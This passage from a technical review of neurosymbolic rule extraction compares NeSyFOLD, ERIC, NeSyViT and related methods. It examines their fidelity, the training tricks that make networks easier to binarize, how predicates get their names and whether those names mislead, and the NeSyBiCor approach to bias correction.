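The clearest difference between the two systems is that NeSyFOLD's rule sets are 23% to 80% smaller than ERIC's, mostly because its rules are shorter. For bathrooms and bedrooms, the workshop paper reports an average of 12 rules for each system, so NeSyFOLD's rules have about 2.3 conditions each and ERIC's about 4.3. With five kinds of room, NeSyFOLD has more rules than ERIC (52 against 36), but they are about half as long. Shorter rules don't always involve fewer filters. For bathrooms and bedrooms, NeSyFOLD's rule sets refer to 16 different filters on average and ERIC's to 11.

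NeSyFOLD's advantage over ERIC in fidelity is smaller than Padalkar and colleagues' averages suggest. Their average for NeSyFOLD, 78%, covers all seven image sets, while their average for ERIC, 70%, covers only the five for which ERIC's developers reported fidelity. On those five sets, NeSyFOLD averages 73%, which reduces the gap from eight points to less than four. On the images of five kinds of room and on the traffic signs, the two systems differ by no more than NeSyFOLD's variation between runs.

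ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took its figures from its developers' papers and closely followed their experimental set-up. The two systems therefore extracted rules from separately trained networks, and each system's fidelity figure measures agreement with its own network. Running both learners on the same activation table would show how much of the difference comes from default rules and how much from the networks and thresholds.

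NeSyFOLD reached 46% fidelity on ten kinds of room with rules learned only from the images the network classified most confidently. The workshop paper reports no such selection, and NeSyFOLD's fidelity there was 23%, well below ERIC's 39%. In the same paper, ERIC also did slightly better on handwritten digits, which the 2024 comparison omits. Its fidelity was 93% against NeSyFOLD's 91%, although its rule sets were about one and a half times as large.

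Because the rules replace the final layers, a combined model with low fidelity is in effect a different classifier. The combined model's output differs from the original network's on 7% of the test images when the classes are bathrooms and bedrooms, and on 54% when there are ten kinds of room. For each of those images, s(CASP) can still give an exact justification of the combined model's answer, but that justification does not explain the original network's different answer.

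## Training the network to suit the rules

Three methods change a network's training so that binarizing it reduces accuracy less. Elite BackProp ties each class to a few strong filters, a sparsity loss from 2025 pushes the filters' outputs towards 0 or 1, and NeSyViT adds a layer with nearly binary outputs to a vision transformer. The extracted rules therefore describe a different network from the one that ordinary training would have produced.

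### Elite BackProp

The developers of ERIC proposed the first method to deal with redundant filters. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, keep a running total during training of how strongly each filter has responded to the images of each class. The K filters with the highest totals are the class's elite. When any other filter responds to an image of that class, the method adds a penalty:

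```
penalty = filter's average activation on the image
          × (filter's total for the class / K-th highest total for the class)
```

Suppose K is 2 and four filters have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for bedrooms. The first two are the elite and incur no penalty. The penalty multiplies the third filter's activations on bedrooms by 60/80, or 0.75, and the fourth's by 8/80, or 0.1. The penalty is heaviest for filters just below the elite, which opens a gap between the elite and the rest. Training minimises the sum of these penalties, times a constant, plus the usual cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability.

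A filter can belong to the elite of several classes. One filter in a network trained on road scenes responded to trees, roads and cyclists before Elite BackProp, and only to trees afterwards.

Kasioumis and colleagues tested the effect by training a decision tree to reproduce the network's answers from binarized activations. For three kinds of road, the tree used 12 filters instead of 44, and its fidelity rose from 82% to 90%. For six kinds of animal, it used 26 filters instead of 54, and its fidelity rose from 58% to 73%. The networks also became slightly more accurate. A method that keeps only the strongest activations in a layer, whatever the class, reached 71% fidelity on the animals, but its tree needed 48 filters. Tying filters to classes therefore seems to matter more for the length of the rules than for their fidelity.

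NeSyFOLD's results follow the same pattern. Padalkar and colleagues retrained their networks with five elite filters per class, or 20 per class for the ten rooms and the traffic signs. On average across the seven image sets, rule-set size fell from 120 to 36, while fidelity rose only from 78% to 80% and accuracy from 75% to 78%. The traffic signs account for two thirds of the rise in fidelity. Fidelity there went from 75% to 85%, with a spread of 13 points between runs. On the two sets of outdoor scenes, fidelity fell slightly.

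The combined model is still 12 points less accurate than the network. Elite BackProp reduces the number of filters that matter, but their outputs remain continuous, and training does not use the threshold that later binarizes them.

### Pushing filters towards 0 or 1

In their 2025 paper, Padalkar and colleagues bring the threshold into the training. They first calculate a threshold θ for each filter with NeSyFOLD's formula and assign K filters to each class. For every image and filter, they then compute

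```
s = 1 / (1 + e^−(norm − θ))
```

This value lies between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when the norm is exactly at the threshold. The target t is 1 if the filter is assigned to the image's class and 0 if it isn't. The sparsity loss measures how far s is from t, averaged over the N images in a batch and all F filters:

```
L_sparsity = − (1 / (N · F)) · Σ [ t · log(s) + (1 − t) · log(1 − s) ]

L_total    = α · L_cross-entropy + β · L_sparsity
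```

Padalkar and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 5. Suppose a filter's threshold θ is 5. A norm of 5.2 gives s = 0.55, which adds 0.60 to the sum if the target is 1 and 0.80 if it is 0. A norm of 9 gives s = 0.98, which adds only 0.02 if the target is 1 but 4.02 if it is 0. Norms near the threshold add a sizeable amount whatever the target, so training moves them away from it. Rounding s to 0 or 1 afterwards still tests whether the norm exceeds θ, but fewer images should now have norms near θ.

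The paper compares five training strategies with Elite BackProp. All figures are averages over the seven image sets.

| Training | Filters assigned to a class | Accuracy, combined model | Rule-set size | Accuracy, network | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | Most active during training | 78% | 36 | 90% | 80% |
| Sparsity loss added halfway | Most active at that point | 77% | 30 | 90% | 79% |
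| Both losses from the start | Most active before training | 86% | 24 | 89% | 87% |
| Both losses from the start | Random | 87% | 17 | 90% | 87% |
| Sparsity loss only | Random | 79% | 14 | 26% | 24% |
| Both losses, without thresholds | Random | 61% | 12 | 81% | 60% |

The thresholds are essential because a norm is never negative. Without subtracting θ, s could not fall below 0.5, so training could not push the unassigned filters towards 0.

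Random assignment with both losses did best overall. On the four sets with two or three classes, its rules were about a point more accurate than the network. They were less accurate than the network on the other two sets, by 10 points on five rooms and 8 points on ten rooms. On those two sets, choosing the most active filters gave slightly more accurate rules than random assignment, but they were longer.

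Padalkar and colleagues suspect that a random choice of filters beats an informed one because the filters that stand out after conventional training are not the best ones for the sparsity loss. Overlap between classes may also contribute. A filter that responds strongly to almost every image will rank near the top for several classes, and if two classes share all their filters, their targets are identical and the sparsity loss does nothing to separate them. Two classes are very unlikely to share all their filters when five are drawn at random from 512 for each class.

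The nine-point gain over Elite BackProp may be partly due to differences in set-up. The Elite BackProp accuracies match those in the 2024 paper, which used a learning rate one tenth as large and, for the ten rooms, only a tenth of the images to learn the rules. The 2025 experiments used all the training images for this.

The success of random assignment also affects how to interpret the rules. A filter on the bedroom list may have had nothing to do with bedrooms before training. If a rule later classifies an image as a bedroom when this filter is active, the connection is real, but it exists because a random draw put the filter on that list. A different draw would have linked another filter to bedrooms.

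### Accurate rules from a network that cannot classify

When Padalkar and colleagues trained only on the sparsity loss, the network's accuracy was no better than guessing: 50% with two kinds of room, 10% with ten, and 3% with 43 kinds of traffic sign. The rules were still 79% accurate on average, slightly better than with Elite BackProp. On the traffic signs, the rules were right for 90% of the images and agreed with the network on 3%.

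The explanation is that the final layers learn to classify only through the cross-entropy loss, so without it their output is arbitrary. The sparsity loss acts on the filters, which come before the final layers, and it still uses the class labels, because an image's class determines its targets. A filter assigned to bedrooms, for example, learns to be active on bedrooms and inactive on everything else. The sparsity loss is therefore itself a form of classification training, and the rule learner only has to match filters to classes.

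Padalkar and colleagues call the result remarkable and describe the combined model as a stand-alone model that does not follow the original. The result shows that rules can be accurate without reflecting how a network's final layers reach their answers. The rules are right 79% of the time and the network 26%, so the rules' accuracy must come from the filters rather than from imitating the network.

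The same caution applies, though less obviously, when the network is accurate. With random assignment and both losses, the network is 90% accurate and the rules are 87% accurate. They must agree on at least 77% of the images, because the network is wrong on only 10% and the rules on only 13%. The reported fidelity of 87% is above this minimum, but much of that agreement would occur even if the final layers and the rules used the filters in quite different ways.

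### A sparse layer on a vision transformer

NeSyViT applies the idea to transformers, which have no filters to binarize. An ordinary vision transformer condenses the image into a list of 768 numbers and passes it to a final classification layer (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025, *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*). NeSyViT replaces that layer with one of 128 neurons, each with an output between 0 and 1. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three losses.

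The first is a contrastive loss, which makes the outputs similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. For image i, it is

```
L_contrastive(i) = − average over p of
                   log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]
```

Here z_i is the list of outputs for image i, scaled to a standard length, and the product z_i · z_p is large when the two lists are similar. The index p runs over the other images in the batch that have the same class as i, and a runs over all the other images in the batch. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and less similar lists.

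The other two losses apply to each output z separately:

```
L_entropy  = − average of [ z · log(z) + (1 − z) · log(1 − z) ]
L_sparsity =   average of |z|
```

The entropy loss is 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and only 0.06 for an output of 0.99 or 0.01, so it pushes outputs towards 0 or 1. The sparsity loss pushes outputs towards 0, which keeps the number of active neurons small. A layer whose outputs were always 0 would minimise both losses but be useless for classification. The contrastive loss prevents this by requiring different classes to have different outputs.

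After training, outputs above 0.5 become facts, and FOLD-SE-M learns rules from them as it does in NeSyFOLD. These are the results, averaged over five runs:

| Images | Accuracy, ordinary transformer | Accuracy, NeSyViT | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 99% | 100% | 2 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91% | 98% | 5 |
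| Five kinds of room | 90% | 98% | 5 |
| Ten kinds of room | 76% | 94% | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 51 |
| Mean | 92.86% | 98% | 11.85 |

Earlier combined models were usually less accurate than the original network, but this one is five points more accurate on average, or three points without the ten rooms.

The comparison cannot show that rules classify better than an ordinary final layer, because the two transformers were trained differently. Padalkar and Gupta trained the ordinary one with the cross-entropy loss, and on the traffic signs they trained NeSyViT with a learning rate ten times as high. The rules use only the 128 outputs, so those outputs must already contain the information that makes the rules accurate. An ordinary classifier trained on the same outputs might do just as well.

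It is also unclear which loss matters most. Padalkar and Gupta credit the entropy loss with making binarization nearly harmless. On the traffic signs, however, they gave the contrastive loss a weight of 4 and the other two losses a weight of 0.001 each, and the combined model was still 98% accurate. The contrastive loss probably mattered most, at least on that set.

Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity. It has no obvious definition in this design, because the modified transformer has no classification layer and so does not classify images itself. One could compare the rules with the ordinary transformer, but that is a separately trained network. On the ten rooms, the accuracies of the rules and the ordinary transformer differ by 18 points, so the two could agree on at most 82% of the images.

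### One neuron for each class

The seven image sets have 9.9 classes on average, and NeSyViT's programs have an average of 10.1 rules and 10.3 different neurons. In other words, there is about one rule and one neuron per class. The program for ten rooms, with `X` left out, is

```
bedroom         :- 14, not 83.
bathroom        :- 81.
dining_room     :- 122, not 97.
office          :- 122.
living_room     :- 43, not 45.
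conference_room :- 43.
kitchen         :- 41.
hotel_room      :- 50.
home_office     :- 14.
waiting_room    :- 83, not 5.
```

One rule classifies an image as a bathroom if neuron 81 is active and the bedroom rule has not already applied. The rule is easy to read but explains very little, because neuron 81 is in effect a bathroom detector, and the transformer has nearly classified the image before the rule is applied. Explaining the classification would require knowing why neuron 81 is active.

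Every ordinary classifier has one output for each class, so one could write the rule "the image is a bathroom if the bathroom output is the highest". A program made up of such rules would have 100% fidelity and one condition per class, but nobody would learn anything from it. NeSyViT's rules come close to this. Measured by rule-set size, such a program is highly readable, so a very small rule set can mean that the network has already done the classification before the rules are applied.

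Some of the rules do combine neurons. Dining rooms and offices share neuron 122, and neuron 97 separates them. Read as a default, the rule classifies an image with neuron 122 active as a dining room unless neuron 97 is also active, which treats offices as unusual dining rooms. A simpler explanation is that the contrastive loss only requires the two classes to have different patterns of active neurons, and these patterns happen to overlap, so the rule learner uses a `not` to distinguish them. None of the programs that Padalkar and Gupta print contains an abnormality predicate, so no exception in them has its own rules.

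The names of the neurons offer limited help, since Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some of them are misleading.

### Explaining a network or replacing its decision layer

Padalkar and Gupta answer the objection that such rules explain little by saying that the rule set is "not merely post-hoc" and acts as the model's decision layer. This is true of NeSyViT, because only the rule set chooses the class in the combined model. A justification from s(CASP) therefore accurately describes the last step of the computation.

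But replacing a decision layer requires different evidence from explaining one. A replacement has to be accurate, but it doesn't have to agree with the original layer, and it should disagree where that layer is wrong. An explanation has to be faithful and have high fidelity. The 2024 NeSyFOLD paper presents the same rules both as a global explanation of the network's predictions and as part of a model that people can use instead of the network. The low fidelity on ten rooms undermines only the claim that the rules explain the network.

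The sparsity loss and NeSyViT are useful to someone who is building a new image classifier and wants its last step to be readable. They can't show how a network already in use makes its decisions, because they retrain the network or remove its classification layer. The retrained network may be just as accurate but rely on different features of the images, so it may lose a bias the old network had or gain a new one.

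The reply also covers only the last step, because NeSyViT's rules begin with the outputs of 128 neurons. The twelve transformer layers that compute those outputs from pixels are no easier to understand than before.

### Newer designs

Padalkar and colleagues (2025) suggest making the rules part of training as a next step. Several recent designs do something similar, but they produce other kinds of logical formulas rather than default rules with abnormality predicates.

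*TT-Sparse* (2026) describes a layer of small truth tables that the network learns along with its other weights. Each table takes a few inputs and outputs exactly 0 or 1. The tables are readable, but the final classifier is a weighted sum of their outputs and the raw inputs, so the decision is not purely logical.

Other designs aim to make the whole network equivalent to a formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that rules extracted after ordinary training never match the network completely. In the paper's own networks, the formula matches the network exactly if every neuron meets a certain condition. Otherwise, it is an approximation with a measurable error.

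Such conditions can be hard to meet. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) studies networks whose units act as logical "and" and "or" once every weight is −6, 0 or 6. Training usually leaves weights in between, so a conversion step removes the small ones and sets the rest to 6 or −6. This can give minor weights too much influence, and some units learn a mixture that no single formula can express. The conversion therefore loses information from the weights, much as NeSyFOLD loses information from activations.

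A network's accuracy before it is converted to discrete logic is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting formula. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) trains several models 30 times each and tests them before and after conversion. One rival design, DLN, performed about as well as one version of the paper's own model before conversion but failed afterward.

In *CRISP*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) start with networks whose last hidden layer can be reduced to 256 ones and zeros. This doesn't reduce accuracy in the fully binary network they tested, because its final layer uses only the signs of its inputs. They keep the final layer and learn rules for the hidden neurons. For each neuron, a rule learner called a Tsetlin machine finds 50 clauses about which pixels are bright or dark, and the clauses vote on whether the neuron is active.

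This design lets Chan and colleagues feed the reconstructed ones and zeros into the network's own final layer and check whether it still classifies the images correctly. On pictures of clothing, it was 78% accurate. On photographs of house numbers, the best set of clauses reproduced 87.5% of the values, which leaves about 32 of the 256 wrong for an average image. Chan and colleagues identify these errors as the main limitation. Unlike NeSyViT's rules, the clauses reach back to the pixels, but there are 12,800 of them.

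*NEUROLOGIC* (2026) builds rules from the internal activations of an already trained network, at whichever layer the user selects. It has been applied to a transformer that classifies text as positive or negative.

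## Giving the predicates names

The last step of NeSyFOLD, by Padalkar and colleagues, automatically replaces the filter numbers in the rules with names, so that `52(X)` becomes `bathtub(X)`. ERIC's filters had been named by hand, each after the object that stood out in the images that activated it most. In their July 2026 review, Sawant and Krejčí still described NeSyFOLD's procedure as the way to label rules from convolutional networks.

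Names have no effect on what the rules do, so the usual measures (accuracy, fidelity and size) cannot detect a bad one. If someone swapped "bed" and "bathtub" throughout a program, all three would stay the same, but every explanation that mentions beds or bathtubs would be wrong.

### From filter 52 to "bathtub"

The procedure needs segmentation masks, which are copies of images in which people have labelled each pixel with the object it belongs to. Padalkar and colleagues use the masks in ADE20k, a public collection that includes a few images of every scene class in their experiments. For each filter that appears in the rules, the procedure works as follows:

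1. It finds the ten ADE20k images on which the filter's feature map has the highest norm.
2. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and uses it as a stencil, so that only the areas where the filter responded remain visible.
3. For each concept in the segmentation mask, such as "door", it computes the share of the visible pixels that have that label.
4. It adds up each concept's shares over the ten images and rescales the totals to add up to 1.
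5. It names the filter after the concept with the highest score, together with any others whose scores are within a set margin of the highest.

In Padalkar and colleagues' example, filter 12 scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer. With a margin of 0.1, its name is `cabinets1_door1`. The name omits drawer because drawer's score is 0.4 below the highest. With a margin of 0.05, the name would be just `cabinets1`. The number after each concept distinguishes filters that share that concept. If another filter already had the name `cabinets1`, filter 12 would become `cabinets2_door1`.

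Names that combine several concepts are ambiguous. For example, one kitchen rule from NeSyFOLD-G, the variant that groups similar filters, contains the predicate `cabinet4_wall5`. NeSyFOLD-G's developers could not tell whether the filters in that group respond to cabinets and walls separately or to areas that contain some of both.

The procedure can also only use concepts that the annotators labelled. In a program for bathrooms and bedrooms, two predicates that indicate bathrooms are named `wall1` and `wall3`. The developers suspect that the filters behind them respond to a pattern on bathroom walls, possibly tiles, but the masks label all such pixels "wall". The traffic signs and handwritten digits have no masks. Padalkar and colleagues suggest generating missing masks with a segmentation tool such as SegGPT, or making them only for each filter's top ten images.

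### What the score rewards

Padalkar and colleagues call the share in step 3 "intersection over union" (IoU), but they divide the overlap between the concept and the visible area by the visible area alone. True IoU divides the overlap by everything that either one covers. Their result therefore doesn't depend on how much of the concept lies outside the visible area.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the filter's feature map leaves 1,000 of them visible. Of these, 600 show wall and 400 show bathtub. The whole image contains 5,000 pixels of wall and 500 of bathtub.

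| Concept | Padalkar and colleagues' score | True IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 600 / 1,000 = 0.60 | 600 / 5,400 = 0.11 |
| Bathtub | 400 / 1,000 = 0.40 | 400 / 1,100 = 0.36 |

The filter responded to most of the bathtub and only a small part of the wall, yet it is named "wall" with any margin below 0.2. Large surfaces have an advantage because they score well by chance. Walls fill half the image, so a filter that responded at random positions would score about 0.5 for wall and 0.05 for bathtub.

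The coarseness of the feature maps adds to the problem. A map of 14 by 14 numbers has one number for every 16 by 16 pixels of the input image, so a response to a small object also leaves some of its surroundings visible. In a photograph of a room, these are often wall or floor. But the formula scores filters that respond to one part of an object more fairly than true IoU does. If a filter responds only to headboards, all the visible pixels may belong to beds, and the rest of each bed doesn't lower the score.

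### Ten images and a threshold

A predicate's name is determined by the ten images on which its filter has the highest norm, but the predicate is true whenever the norm exceeds the threshold, which can be much lower. In the earlier example of a filter with a norm of 10 on one class and 2 on nine others, the threshold was 3.36. An image with a norm of 5 would make the predicate true but would never be among the top ten.

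Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examine what such checks can establish in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They imagine a neuron that is active on pets and test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table compares four possible names for it.

| Name | Share of active images that show it | Share of images showing it that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
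| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column, which uses only images that activate the neuron, can't separate "pet" from "animal", and the second can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU identifies the right name. NeSyFOLD uses the score in the first column, but computes it over pixels instead of whole images.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. One randomly removes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific, and the other adds labels, which makes it too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they examined passed, including true IoU and correlation.

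In default rules, one column matters for positive conditions and the other for negated ones. A reader who sees `bed(X)` in a rule concludes that the image shows a bed, which is safe if nearly all images that activate the filter show one. Concluding from `not bed(X)` that there is no bed is safe only if nearly all images with beds activate the filter. A filter that responds only to beds with white sheets could be named "bed" based on its top images, and `not bed(X)` would then be true of every bedroom with dark sheets. NeSyFOLD's procedure never checks whether a filter misses images in this way, even though negated conditions and exceptions make up much of a typical program.

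### Do filters match their names?

Padalkar and colleagues tested how well filters "adhere" to their names on three image sets with three classes each. For each set, they extracted one program from an ordinary network and one from a network trained with Elite BackProp, which ties each class to a few strong filters. They named the predicates using four margins, from 0.05 to 0.2.

They then went through the test images that the combined model classified correctly. For each image, they found the rule that applied and its true predicates, masked the image with the corresponding feature maps, and checked by eye whether the named concepts were visible. If a name contained several concepts, one visible concept was enough.

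Adherence rose with the margin, as Padalkar and colleagues expected, because a larger margin produces longer names. Suppose one concept is visible in 60% of the masked images and an unrelated one in 50%. A name with both concepts would succeed on 80% of the images, since only 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% show neither. The filter would be no more selective, and the reader would know less about what it responds to.

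In the comparison between training methods, the filters trained with Elite BackProp had higher adherence overall. Their names also contained fewer concepts at every margin, so longer names cannot explain the difference. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the higher adherence to these filters focusing on smaller areas and fewer concepts.

The choice of images probably made adherence look better than it is. For example, if the bathtub filter responds to a white worktop and the rules therefore classify a kitchen as a bathroom, the study leaves that image out, even though the name fails there. The study covers only true predicates, so it provides no evidence about conditions such as `not bed(X)`. It also has no baseline for how much adherence arises by chance. Many photographs of rooms show some wall, even after masking, so the name "wall" would suit almost any filter. Shuffling the names among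 the filters and repeating the check would provide that baseline.

### Misnamed neurons in NeSyViT

NeSyViT, the version for vision transformers, uses the same procedure with heatmaps of the transformer's attention in place of feature maps. For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, Padalkar and Gupta print this program, shown here without `target` and `X`:

```
bedroom  :- bed1.
bathroom :- not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1.
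kitchen  :- refrigerator2.
```

They also inspected the five images that most activated each of its three neurons. The neuron behind `bed1` consistently responded to beds. The other two responded to a mixture of features with no clear concept. Padalkar and Gupta explain that neurons in a transformer often attend to several regions and concepts at once.

They still use the names to explain the second rule: an image with no bed and no kitchen objects must be a bathroom. That sounds reasonable, but the rule depends on one of the two neurons without a clear concept. Because the training rewards different outputs for different classes, this neuron may be active on kitchens as a whole, and its name may just list the objects that happened to be in them.

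In another program for the same three rooms, one of the names must be wrong. The interpreter first tries the rule `bedroom :- not shower_screen1`. If the `shower_screen1` neuron responded only to shower screens, it would be inactive on nearly all kitchens, and the program would classify them as bedrooms. But NeSyViT is 99% accurate on these rooms, so nearly all kitchens must activate the neuron, and "not a bedroom" would be a better name for it.

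The names for the ten rooms are stranger still. Neuron 14 is `bed1` and neuron 83 is `bed2`, which gives the following rules, among others:

```
bedroom      :- bed1, not bed2.
kitchen      :- floor1.
home_office  :- bed1.
waiting_room :- bed2, not bathtub1.
```

Taken literally, the rule defines a waiting room as a room with a bed and no bathtub. The combined model is still 94% accurate, so the neurons evidently separate the rooms well and the problem is the names. The small number of images with masks may be part of the cause. If ADE20k has only a few waiting rooms, the top ten images for a waiting-room neuron will include other rooms that hardly activate it, and the procedure counts their furniture too.

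Naming is easier when the possible concepts are few and known in advance. In an experiment in *Logic of Hypotheses*, a network reads a three-by-three board on which handwritten digits stand for X, O and blank. It has three output units for each square. After training the network, the researchers checked whether each unit consistently responded to one of the three symbols and, if so, named the unit after that symbol. Because there were only three candidates and every digit was labelled, they could check all the cases instead of only the ten strongest.

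### Logical combinations as names

NetDissect, an earlier method, gave each filter the one concept with the highest true IoU. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) instead combines concepts with "and", "or" and "not" to describe filters that no single word describes. The search keeps the ten best single concepts, extends each with a further concept, keeps the ten best again, and repeats this until the formulas contain ten concepts.

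They applied the method to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. NetDissect had named one filter "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, showed that the filter responds to sports fields in general, such as tennis courts and baseball fields, but not to football fields.

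Longer formulas also give different names to filters that would otherwise share one. The proportion of unique names rose from 42% with one concept per filter to 97% with three. In NeSyFOLD's rules, longer formulas could replace numbered names like `bed1`, `bed2` and `bed3` with descriptions of how the filters differ. The rules would be harder to read, though, because a rule with three predicates could expand into thirty concepts while its measured size stayed at three.

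Some formulas contain exceptions of their own. For example, one filter's best description was "water or river, and not blue". If a default rule used that filter's predicate, part of the rule's exception would be inside the predicate, where neither the rule learner nor s(CASP) could reveal it.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 filters by hand and found that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Some of the others detected concepts that the annotations had no word for. For example, they interpreted the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails. The average IoU was only 0.099, so even ten concepts leave much of a typical filter's behaviour unexplained.

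These formulas also describe only strong responses, because Mu and Andreas count a position as active only if its activation is in the top 0.5% for that filter. To cover weaker responses, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide each neuron's activations into several ranges and find a formula for each range. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that for some ranges most neurons get the same labels, typically colours and backgrounds such as "sky or blue". It interprets these activations as having no specific role. If a NeSyFOLD threshold fell within such a range, the predicate would be true of many images for reasons unrelated to its name.

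### Names from language models

Language models can name neurons without segmentation masks, so the names are not limited to what annotators labelled. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) normally gives each neuron one description. A variant gives several when the neuron responds to unrelated things, and drops descriptions that are too similar. For one neuron, it returned polka dots and metal textures, and described both as mostly black and white. Padalkar and Gupta plan to try GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, for naming NeSyViT's neurons.

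Abnormality predicates such as `ab1` need another method, because they have no filters of their own and so no top images. Their meaning comes entirely from their rules. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can name a predicate from rules alone. They replaced names in small logic programs with placeholders such as `h0` and asked seven models for suggestions, three times each. Each model then chose among its own suggestions, and four models scored every candidate 1, 0.5 or 0.

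GPT-4o, o3-mini and Command R+ named every predicate correctly in a program about the familiar subject of family relationships, while the three smallest models got few or none right. In a program about arithmetic, one predicate meant "is a divisor of", but the model judges gave higher scores to names meaning "is divisible by", which reverses the relation. The 14 people who scored the same candidates chose the correct name.

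People were not reliable judges either. For a predicate that meant "parent", eight of the 14 judges gave full or partial credit to "ancestor". Another test used a real set of rules about chemical structures, with 24 predicates to name. Gentili and colleagues could not tell without a chemist whether the suggested names were meaningful, and they count this test as a failure.

Much stronger models have appeared since, so these error rates are out of date. But a better model would not solve the main problem for rules extracted from a network. Take the exception to the forest-road rule in an earlier example:

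```
ab1 :- not trees3, house3_building1.
```

A language model might suggest "built-up area", which is a sensible summary if `trees3` responds to trees and `house3_building1` to houses. If either name is wrong, the new name is wrong too, and the error can't be detected from the rules alone. To detect it, the language model would need images on which the filters are active and images on which they are not.

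### When names mislead

A faithful rule can still mislead if one of its predicates is badly named. NeSyViT's waiting-room rule determines the combined model's answer, and that answer depends partly on neuron 83. But a reader who trusts the neuron's name, `bed2`, would conclude that the model mistakes waiting-room furniture for beds, and might look for nonexistent errors in the training data.

Sensible names carry the opposite risk because readers have no reason to check them. Suppose a filter responds to white tiles, and most of its top images show tiled bathrooms with large bathtubs. The procedure may name it "bathtub", which produces the rule `bathroom :- bathtub`. The rule looks like common sense, but the model would classify a tiled kitchen as a bathroom. The name "white tiles" would make this weakness obvious.

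Changing the image is a more direct way to test a name. Mu and Andreas found a filter that contributed strongly to the class "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". They caution that a good match between a filter and a description is only a correlation and does not prove that the network encodes the concept. VisionLogic, a later rule-extraction system, uses causal tests to connect its predicates to visual concepts.

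Accurate names matter even more if people write new rules with them. Padalkar and colleagues propose classifying beach photographs without retraining the network, by adding a rule such as this one:

```
target(X,'beach') :- sand(X), water(X).
```

The rules that NeSyFOLD learns work equally well with numbers in place of predicate names, because the learner chose the filters by how well they separate the classes. Here a person chooses the filters by name, so if the "sand" filter actually responds to pale, even surfaces, the rule could classify a swimming pool with a concrete edge as a beach.

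## Correcting a network through its extracted rules

Writing a new rule by hand changes the combined model but leaves the network unchanged. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues, 2024) presents NeSyBiCor, a method that uses extracted rules to retrain the network itself. A person reads the rules and lists the concepts that the network should and should not use for each class. Retraining adds a loss based on these lists, and rules extracted from the retrained network show whether the unwanted concepts are gone.

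The method targets shortcuts that a network learns from its training images. Padalkar and colleagues cite a well-known classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background. Such a shortcut can fail on photographs from another source.

### Desert roads and the sky

The running example is a VGG16 network that classifies images as desert roads or streets. One rule extracted from it uses a filter named `sky1` to identify desert roads. A person might object to this rule because street images can show sky too. For desert roads, Padalkar and colleagues list sky and buildings as undesired concepts, and ground, sand and desert as desired ones.

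NeSyBiCor then translates each concept into a list of numbers, called a concept vector. For sky, it uses `sky1` and `sky2`, the filters that have "sky" in their names and count in favour of desert roads. For each filter, it finds the ten training images that activate the filter most, writes out each 14-by-14 feature map as a list of 196 numbers, and averages the ten lists. It then averages the two filters' results to get the concept vector for sky.

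Retraining minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus a similarity loss:

```
L_similarity = Σ_i Σ_j [ λ_B · Σ_b cos(r_ij, r_b) − λ_G · Σ_g cos(r_ij, r_g) ]

L_total      = L_cross-entropy + L_similarity
```

Here r_ij is the feature map of filter j on image i, r_b is the vector of an undesired concept, and r_g is the vector of a desired one. Cos is cosine similarity, which NeSyFOLD-G also uses to compare feature maps. The formula does not mention classes, but b and g presumably range over the lists for image i's class, since buildings are undesired for desert roads and desired for streets. Padalkar and colleagues set λ_B to 0.05 and λ_G to 0.001, so the penalty for similarity to undesired concepts has 50 times the weight of the reward for similarity to desired ones.

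Suppose feature maps had only four cells, two at the top and two at the bottom, and the vector for sky were (4, 4, 0, 0). A filter with the map (3, 3, 0, 0) has a similarity of 1 to it and adds 0.05 to the loss, while one with the map (0, 0, 3, 3) adds nothing.

The penalty therefore depends on where a filter responds, not on what it responds to. A filter for treetops that is active across the top of the image gets the same penalty as a filter for sky. A filter that responds only to a strip of sky near the horizon may get little of the penalty.

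Filters can also change during retraining. For example, a network that can no longer use clear blue sky may start to use clouds. Every five epochs (passes through the training images), NeSyBiCor therefore extracts a new set of rules, computes new concept vectors and averages them with the old ones. Retraining lasts 50 epochs. If no filter in the rules is labelled with a concept, that concept has no vector and the loss cannot act on it.

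After retraining, the rules for desert roads and streets contain no predicate named after the sky. The only filter that counts in favour of desert roads is `ground1_road1`, and the rules are still 97% accurate.

### Results on six sets of scenes

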